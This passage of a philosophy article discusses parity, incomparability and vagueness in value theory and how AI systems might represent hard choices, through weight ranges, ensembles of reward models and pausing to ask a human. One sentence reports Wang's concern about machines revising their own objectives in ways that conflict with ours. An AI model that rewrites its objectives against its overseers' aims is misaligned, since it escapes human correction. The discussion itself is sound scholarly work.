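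The new notion of preference also makes it easier to find examples of incomparability. It is hard to think of two options between which we are *required* to have no reason-based preference. Rabinowicz considers Sophie's Choice, in which a mother must decide which of her children to save. But if she ought not to weigh one child against the other, that seems to be a moral requirement and not a fact about value. He finds a better example in admiration. We admire Isaac Newton and Mother Teresa in such different ways that we may admire neither more than the other, nor both equally. If this is true of every permissible way of admiring them, they are incomparable.

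Chang could respond with her chaining argument, using a series of ever more admirable physicists that ends with Newton. Rabinowicz must say that comparability is lost somewhere in the series, but his model makes the loss less abrupt than it was for Raz. In *Value and Preference Relations*, Rossi (2015) mentions a weaker premise that could replace Chang's. If two things are fully comparable, meaning that a gap between them is impermissible, then a small change to one of them might make a gap permissible but could not make it required. We can't apply this premise repeatedly along a whole series, because after one step the two things may no longer be fully comparable.

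### Gustafsson's symmetry principle

Rabinowicz matches each ordinary relation with an attitude but has none for parity. Johan Gustafsson objected in 2013 that values and preferences should be symmetrical, with a preference relation for every value relation. On his view, two careers are on a par if and only if we are required to hold them "preferentially on a par". His main argument is that every consideration for or against parity among values seems to apply equally to preferences. For example, someone convinced by the small-improvement and chaining arguments could restate both in terms of the preferences we are required to have.

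Rossi (2014), in *Sur la symétrie présumée entre valeurs et préférences*, answers that this depends on what a preference is. If preferences are judgements of value, the symmetry is easy to establish, but the definition becomes circular, since careers are then on a par if we ought to judge them to be on a par. If preferences are differences in degrees of favouring, Gustafsson has to explain how two degrees of favouring could be on a par. He could borrow Chang's idea of a difference that is more than zero but favours neither side. Rossi, drawing on Carlson's criticism of that idea, doubts that it can be made clear without turning into an ordinary preference or a gap.

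Gustafsson also grants that people may sometimes prefer either of two options. To allow for this, he says you can hold law and philosophy on a par in a weak sense and still prefer law. Rossi replies that no value relation would match this combined attitude, because if two careers are on a par, neither is better. So Gustafsson must give up either symmetry or the variety of permissible preferences.

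Rossi's reply to the symmetry principle is persuasive, but Gustafsson has some reason to suspect that the model leaves something out. A person torn between law and philosophy often neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Rabinowicz can only call this a gap, which is also the attitude he thinks incomparability requires. On his model, the person has the same attitude whether the options are on a par or incomparable, and the two cases differ only in which other attitudes would be permissible.

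### Which explains which?

Chang criticised Gert's intervals in 2005, but she does not appear to have published a direct reply to Rabinowicz's model. Her own account suggests that she would disagree with its order of explanation. Rabinowicz holds that the two careers are on a par because people may prefer either, whereas Chang starts from how the careers differ in value and holds that people may choose either *because* they are on a par.

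Chang could ask why several weightings of security and excitement are equally justified, if not because the careers are on a par. Rabinowicz can answer that the reasons for a preference come from the salary and the work, and that parity isn't a further fact that adds to them. Defenders of fitting-attitudes analyses usually answer this way, but they still have to explain why the salary and the work don't justify only one weighting.

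Rabinowicz's model may appeal to someone who accepts parity but doubts that people create reasons by an act of will. It lets us describe commitment more simply, as adopting one of the permissible weightings and acting on it. But that description does not explain why a person should stick to the weighting tomorrow, or why it would matter if someone else had picked it for her.

### Adding vagueness

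Rabinowicz holds that parity and vagueness are compatible. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009), he questions Broome's argument that vagueness leaves no room for a gap between better and worse. He also adds vagueness to his own model by allowing it to be indeterminate which orderings are permissible.

Suppose every clearly permissible ordering ranks Broome's legal career at $151,000, which is at the edge of the gap, above philosophy. One further ordering, which gives enormous weight to intellectual excitement, ranks it below. If it is indeterminate whether that ordering is permissible, it is also indeterminate whether the legal career is better than philosophy or on a par with it. The same career at $150,000 could still be definitely on a par with philosophy. This is another counterexample to the collapsing principle, and it seems consistent.

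The model also applies to Sartre's student, who turns down the safe journey on Monday and takes the dangerous one on Tuesday. No permissible ordering without gaps supports both choices. It would have to rank staying at least as high as the safe journey and the dangerous journey at least as high as staying, even though the dangerous journey is worse than the safe one. Rabinowicz could therefore agree with Broome that something is wrong with the pair of choices, while holding that each is permissible on its own. That would not settle Broome's dispute with Chang, because the student's preferences may have changed overnight.

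### Degrees of commensurability

Broome's other reason for favouring vagueness was that hard comparisons seem to come in degrees. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, explain this without vagueness. They call two things "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good, which includes parity. Incommensurable things are closer to being commensurable the more the permissible orderings agree. If nearly all of them rank X above Y, X is "almost better". For example, Einstein and Bach may be incommensurable in genius. Replacing Bach with Chopin, then Schumann, then Salieri makes it steadily easier to favour Einstein, until he is the greater genius.

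In the careers example, suppose that every trade-off rate from 0.5 to 0.6 is permissible. Leaving ties aside, these rates produce the two orderings already given and a third, which ranks law with a raise first, philosophy second and law last. Law ranks above philosophy in one of the three orderings, and law with a raise ranks above philosophy in two. The raise brings the legal career closer to being better than philosophy, but the two careers are still on a par.

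Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the permissible orderings to the members of a jury, a comparison that has a parallel in the ensemble design for AI agents explored by Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. If the jurors are unanimous that X ranks above Y, the verdict is that X is better. If only a large majority ranks it higher, the verdict should be that X is almost better. The distinction matters because majorities can lead in a circle. Suppose three jurors rank four options as follows:

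| Rank | Juror 1 | Juror 2 | Juror 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | C | B | A |
| Second | B | A | D |
| Third | A | D | C |
| Bottom | D | C | B |

Two of the three jurors rank B above A, two rank C above B, and two rank D above C. Yet all three rank A above D, so a series of steps that each look like an improvement ends with something definitely worse. This is a strengthened version of Condorcet's voting paradox, and it can arise even when the majorities are large. With n options arranged in the same way, (n − 2)/(n − 1) of the jurors support each step, which is 99% when there are 101 options.

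Hájek and Rabinowicz mainly apply this result to Derek Parfit's puzzle about populations. The puzzle starts with many people who have excellent lives, then repeatedly makes the population much larger and the lives slightly worse. Each step may seem an improvement, but the series ends with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit found it repugnant to conclude that this last population is better than the first. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that some of the steps are only almost improvements, which we mistake for real ones. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, consider degrees of incommensurability an advance, but argue that using them to avoid the repugnant conclusion has serious drawbacks, partly because another argument reaches it from weaker assumptions.

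It is also unclear how to count the jurors. If we count orderings, law ranks above philosophy in one of the three, but if we count the rates between 0.5 and 0.6, law ranks higher at half of them. With the raise, these shares become two-thirds and about three-quarters. Hájek and Rabinowicz let some orderings weigh more than others, for instance because they are more reasonable. They choose the weights to fit the value judgements we already accept, and they attach no importance to the exact numbers. Weights chosen this way are enough to show that our judgements can be consistent, but they aren't independent evidence that the judgements are correct.

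A defender of vagueness could use the same mathematics. The orderings would become sharpenings of "better", and "almost better" would become "almost determinately better". Hájek and Rabinowicz accept this as a possible alternative and don't claim to refute it. They prefer their own interpretation mainly because they accept the fitting-attitudes analysis and think it is permissible to weigh the relevant considerations in different ways.

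## What each view would require of a machine

Suppose a machine has to choose between options that it scores on two criteria. Option A scores 8 on the first and 3 on the second, B scores 3 and 8, and A+, a slightly improved A, scores 8.5 and 3. The machine multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The two weights sum to 1, and the first criterion's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. The numbers are only an illustration, because Chang denies that different values share a common unit.

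| Weight on the first criterion | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

A machine that used only the weight 0.5 would find A and B equal, and would rank A+ above B because of the small improvement. A+ beats A at every weight in the range, but B beats both at 0.4 and loses to both at 0.6, so the small improvement doesn't settle the comparison with B. An improvement large enough to settle it would be an option that scored more than 10.5 on the first criterion and 3 on the second, which would beat B at every weight in the range.

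### Four readings of the range

On the ignorance view, one weight is correct, but the machine doesn't know which. If every weight in the range is equally likely, each option's expected score is its score at a weight of 0.5, so the machine should choose A+ over B. If it could learn the exact weight before choosing, its expected score would rise from 5.75 to about 5.9, which may or may not be worth the effort of asking.

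On the vagueness view, each weight is a sharpening of a vague standard. Elson thinks people may pick arbitrarily in such cases, so the machine's designers could stipulate a weight. Broome would be less comfortable with this, because he thinks neither choice is definitely permissible.

For Rabinowicz, each weight produces a permissible preference ordering, so the machine may choose either A+ or B, but not A when A+ is available. His model doesn't require the machine to ask anyone, but if it acts for a client who already prefers B, choosing A+ would serve her badly.

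If A+ and B are on a par in Chang's sense, the machine should stop and ask a human to commit to one of them. Neither an average nor a stipulated weight can replace that commitment.

| Reading | What the machine stores besides the scores and the range | What it does about A+ and B | What it might ask a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | How likely each weight is | Chooses A+ or investigates | Which weight is right? |
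| Vagueness | A stipulated weight, if any | Applies the stipulation | How should we define "better" here? |
| Permissible preferences | The client's preference, if known | Chooses either | Which do you prefer? |
| Parity | Past commitments | Stops | What will you commit to? |

The theories therefore differ much more in what the machine does next than in what it stores. Because the scores and the range don't show which reading is correct, a programmer who wants the machine to stop for parity but flip a coin for vagueness would have to label the cases by hand, and philosophers disagree about those labels.

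Chang could reply that a range of weights represents disagreement among weightings rather than parity. The range also can't represent incomparability, because every weight ranks all the options. Its ends are sharp, so the comparison is hard at a score of 10.5 but settled at 10.51. Broome doesn't find such sharp boundaries credible. A designer could blur them, but the machine would still have to either flag a given case or not.

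### Choosing more than once

A machine that treats each hard comparison separately can make itself worse off. Suppose it swaps A+ for B, and later swaps B for A. It ends with A, which is worse than A+ at every weight. Each swap has some weight in the range that supports it, but no single weight supports both, because the first needs a weight of at most about 0.476 and the second needs at least 0.5. Sartre's student faced such a choice once, but a machine might face thousands, and anyone who controlled the order of the offers could leave it progressively worse off.

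Sticking to one weight prevents the loss, whether that weight is an average, a stipulation or one person's permissible ordering. A less restrictive rule is for the machine to record the options it gives up and refuse anything worse than one of them. It could still swap A+ for B, but it couldn't then swap B for A.

Chang accepts such losses in rational people, but they are harder to accept in a machine, because a person may have come to want something different, while a machine running the same program has only failed to keep track. A human who makes both swaps is entitled to take the loss, but a useful machine would at least remind them that they once had A+.

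Storing a person's commitment helps only if the machine can determine which other choices it applies to. Laitinen and Sahlgren pointed out in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022) that a robot programmed to favour one option over another may face a new hard choice when someone improves the rejected option. A record that the person chose B over A doesn't settle whether the machine should choose B over A+, an improved version of A. Recording the commitment as a numerical weight, such as 0.4, would settle that choice, but it would also settle many others that the person never considered.

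### Can a machine represent a hard comparison?

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that machine learning can't represent parity. It needs an objective function, which reduces everything good or bad about an outcome to one number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. He mainly criticizes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines learn what a person values by observing her choices. If Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, the machine can't conclude that she thinks the pie is at least as good, because she may think the two are on a par and have chosen for a reason she created herself.

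Goodman applies this to a hiring algorithm that is supposed to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of algorithmic fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three conditions behind them are generally incompatible. Goodman concludes that some of these definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one. But the incompatibility means only that we must give something up. One definition might still be better than the others, or "fair" might be vague. And even if a single number can't represent a hard comparison, a machine can store several, as it does with a range of weights. Goodman's remaining claim, that a machine can't commit for us, depends on Chang's view that people create reasons by an act of will.

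Wang looks more closely at how machines handle several objectives, which is usually by scalarisation, or combining them into one score with fixed weights. A self-driving car's planner, for example, typically adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort and progress and picks the path with the best total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that they are ethically correct. Fixed weights always produce a winner or a tie, so the method never classifies a comparison as hard.

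The other common method is to list the Pareto set, meaning the options that no alternative beats on one criterion while at least matching them on the rest. A+ and B both belong to it. An option that scored 0 and 8.1 would too, even though B beats it at every weight in the range. If A and B were the only options, both would be in the set even if they were exactly equal. As Wang argues, belonging to the set doesn't show that a comparison is hard.

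Wang's own suggestion, which he has not tested, is an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights, in which one option counts as better than another only if every model scores it higher. Models with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 both score A+ above A, but only one scores it above B, so the machine would flag the comparison with B as hard. Wang distinguishes this from robust optimisation, a family of methods for choosing well when the right weights are unknown, because he thinks there may be no right weights to know. In the example, though, both methods could store the same range of weights. A robust optimiser that maximised the worst possible score would choose A+, whose worst score is 5.2, over B, whose worst is 5.0, while the ensemble would flag the choice as hard. The ensemble's result would also depend heavily on which weights its designer allowed. If the range had started at 0.48,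 every model would have scored A+ above B.

Laitinen and Sahlgren think that parity is harder to build into a machine than its rivals because it isn't transitive. They argue that scores for individual items would not be enough, so training data would have to record how each pair of items compares. The example suggests that scores can be enough, since three options' scores and a range of weights make A+ better than A while leaving both hard to compare with B. The rival theories need the same pattern anyway, because neither "it is indeterminate which is better" nor "nobody knows which is better" is transitive. Laitinen and Sahlgren are more convincing when they warn that the scores are difficult to get right. A tenth car adds much less to someone's life than the first, and a lie that would normally be wrong may be fine in a game. A machine that misses such differences will also misjudge which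 comparisons are hard.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) offers another way to represent hard comparisons, without a range of weights. It keeps the considerations for each option separate instead of subtracting one side from the other. A person is conflicted when strong considerations of similar weight support both options, and indifferent when little supports either, as when a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. With a weight of 0.5, A and B each get 2.5 points and A+ gets 2.75. If an option must lead by at least a tenth of the two options' combined points to win, A+ still doesn't beat B.

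In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that a system can learn people's preferences with considerably fewer questions if they can report indecision. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can reliably tell a hard comparison from indifference or uncertainty, but in the simulations even a general report of indecision helped. Engineers therefore have a reason to record hard comparisons whether or not parity exists, although simulations can't show how accurately real people would report them.

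### Language models

Wang does not think his argument about scalarisation applies directly to language models, because he denies that they are decision-makers. In his view, a language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona plays the part of someone deciding by predicting text, but it has no desire for seafood or good weather. He says the same of agents built on language models, even though they can act directly.

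This is hard to reconcile with how people now use these systems. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested several "decision models" built on language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which take a description of a situation and a list of options and return a probability for each option. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, report that people increasingly use language models to make or support high-stakes decisions. Wang treats a self-driving car as a clear case of a decision-maker, though it doesn't want to arrive anywhere either. The car's planner does score its options with an explicit formula, which a language model may lack. That is a good reason to doubt that his structural argument covers language models, but it doesn't mean they decide nothing, since an applicant rejected by a language-model agent still loses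 the job.

Whether these models detect hard comparisons is then an empirical question, and most of the recent studies weren't designed to answer it. A decision model that gives two options a 50% probability each might be uncertain or might be treating them as equal or on a par, and Wang is right that we can't tell which from the probabilities alone. Yamin and colleagues look for the cost function that best explains a model's choices, which assumes that its preferences fit on one scale. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that language models' decisions are consistent with maximising utility. That fits Chang's description of current AI, but someone can find a comparison hard and still choose consistently.

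Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, asked models for their views on contested issues such as nuclear power and sex work, on a five-point scale. The models rarely declared neutrality and were often incoherent. But the only neutral answer on the scale expressed indifference, which Chang distinguishes from parity, so a model that recognised parity would have had no way to report it. The results are therefore poor evidence that the models miss hard choices.

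The most relevant evidence comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), in which seven models chose repeatedly between pairs of items. In one task, the models had to decide whom a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers found that random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain such cycles, and that a mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better.

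This looks like Rabinowicz's set of permissible orderings, but having several rankings doesn't show that a model treats each of them as permissible. The same thing happened when Chawla and colleagues asked which of two cities had more people. DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had several rankings of 50 American cities, with Denver third in two of them and 41st in another. Those rankings reflect confusion about a fact. A model that answers from one ranking at a time would sometimes choose A+ over B and sometimes B over A+, without any sign that the comparison was hard. Wang's ensemble would instead check whether the rankings agreed before it answered.

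### Stopping to ask a human

Chang's Parity Model project aims to build systems that do stop at hard choices. According to Oxford's Faculty of Law, it will run for one year, using simplified "toy" models, with a safety grant from UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body. Chang leads it with the roboticist Nick Hawes. Their team includes the engineers Luigi Bonassi and James Wilson, the benchmarking specialist Oishi Deb, Sian Gooding of DeepMind and the philosopher and logician Kit Fine. In the strand on recruitment, the system would flag a hard choice between two candidates, and the hiring committee would say which values matter most. Their answer would affect both that appointment and how the algorithm treats later ones. The team is also prototyping an app that uses language models to identify a user's hard choices, explain the values at stake and elicit possible commitments.

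The faculty describes plans and prototypes, not test results, so its account doesn't show how reliably such a system can recognise a hard choice. The recruitment design also raises the earlier problem of which later choices a commitment should govern. Chang allows people to withdraw a commitment a moment after making it, but next month's applicants would face a standard that this month's committee adopted for a different pair of candidates. Goodman leads a separate early-stage project with Chang and Russell to help military commanders recognise and navigate hard choices.

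Wang objects that Chang has not explained why machines must recognise hard choices, since people have long let ordinary software choose for them without requiring this. He also thinks that referring every hard choice to a human would often defeat the purpose of delegating. A self-driving car that kept handing control back to its driver would be dangerous. Laitinen and Sahlgren note that a delivery robot could stop and phone its user, but that this would limit the use of fully autonomous robots.

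Asking people to choose a general rule may work better than asking them to decide each case. Wang describes a study of how far a donated liver should travel, in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies, identified those that another policy clearly beat, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. The chosen policy then ranks patients automatically. Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that designers can commit on others' behalf in advance, just as nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting takes place. That worry is more serious for career decisions than for liver allocation, because most of us would want the rule for livers settled before we know which patients it will favour.

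If no human can answer in time, the machine could choose at random. Wang thinks this is sometimes appropriate, and Laitinen and Sahlgren think the idea deserves a closer look. In the example, the machine could flip a coin between A+ and B but should exclude A. Wang also considers letting a machine revise its own objectives until it has a preference. He says no known technology lets machines do this as people do, and that it could be dangerous if their new objectives conflicted with ours.

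Chang's reason for making a machine stop at hard comparisons depends on parity, since she thinks uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness all permit a coin flip. If one of these explains hard comparisons instead, then by her own argument the machine doesn't have to stop. She told Cherwell that designing AI to recognise hard cases is "a necessary fix" for alignment, but her case for that also assumes that parity exists.

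Chang's argument about uncertainty, however, is too quick, because she compares uncertain options to two black boxes and a machine may know more than that about its options. If the weight is unknown but every value in the range is equally likely, A+ is a better bet than B, so the machine shouldn't flip a coin. It may also have good reason to ask a human which weight is right. Chang herself mentions systems that learn an uncertain reward function by interacting with people. A designer who rejects parity could keep much of Chang's system, including the pause, but would have the machine ask what the person values instead of asking for a commitment.
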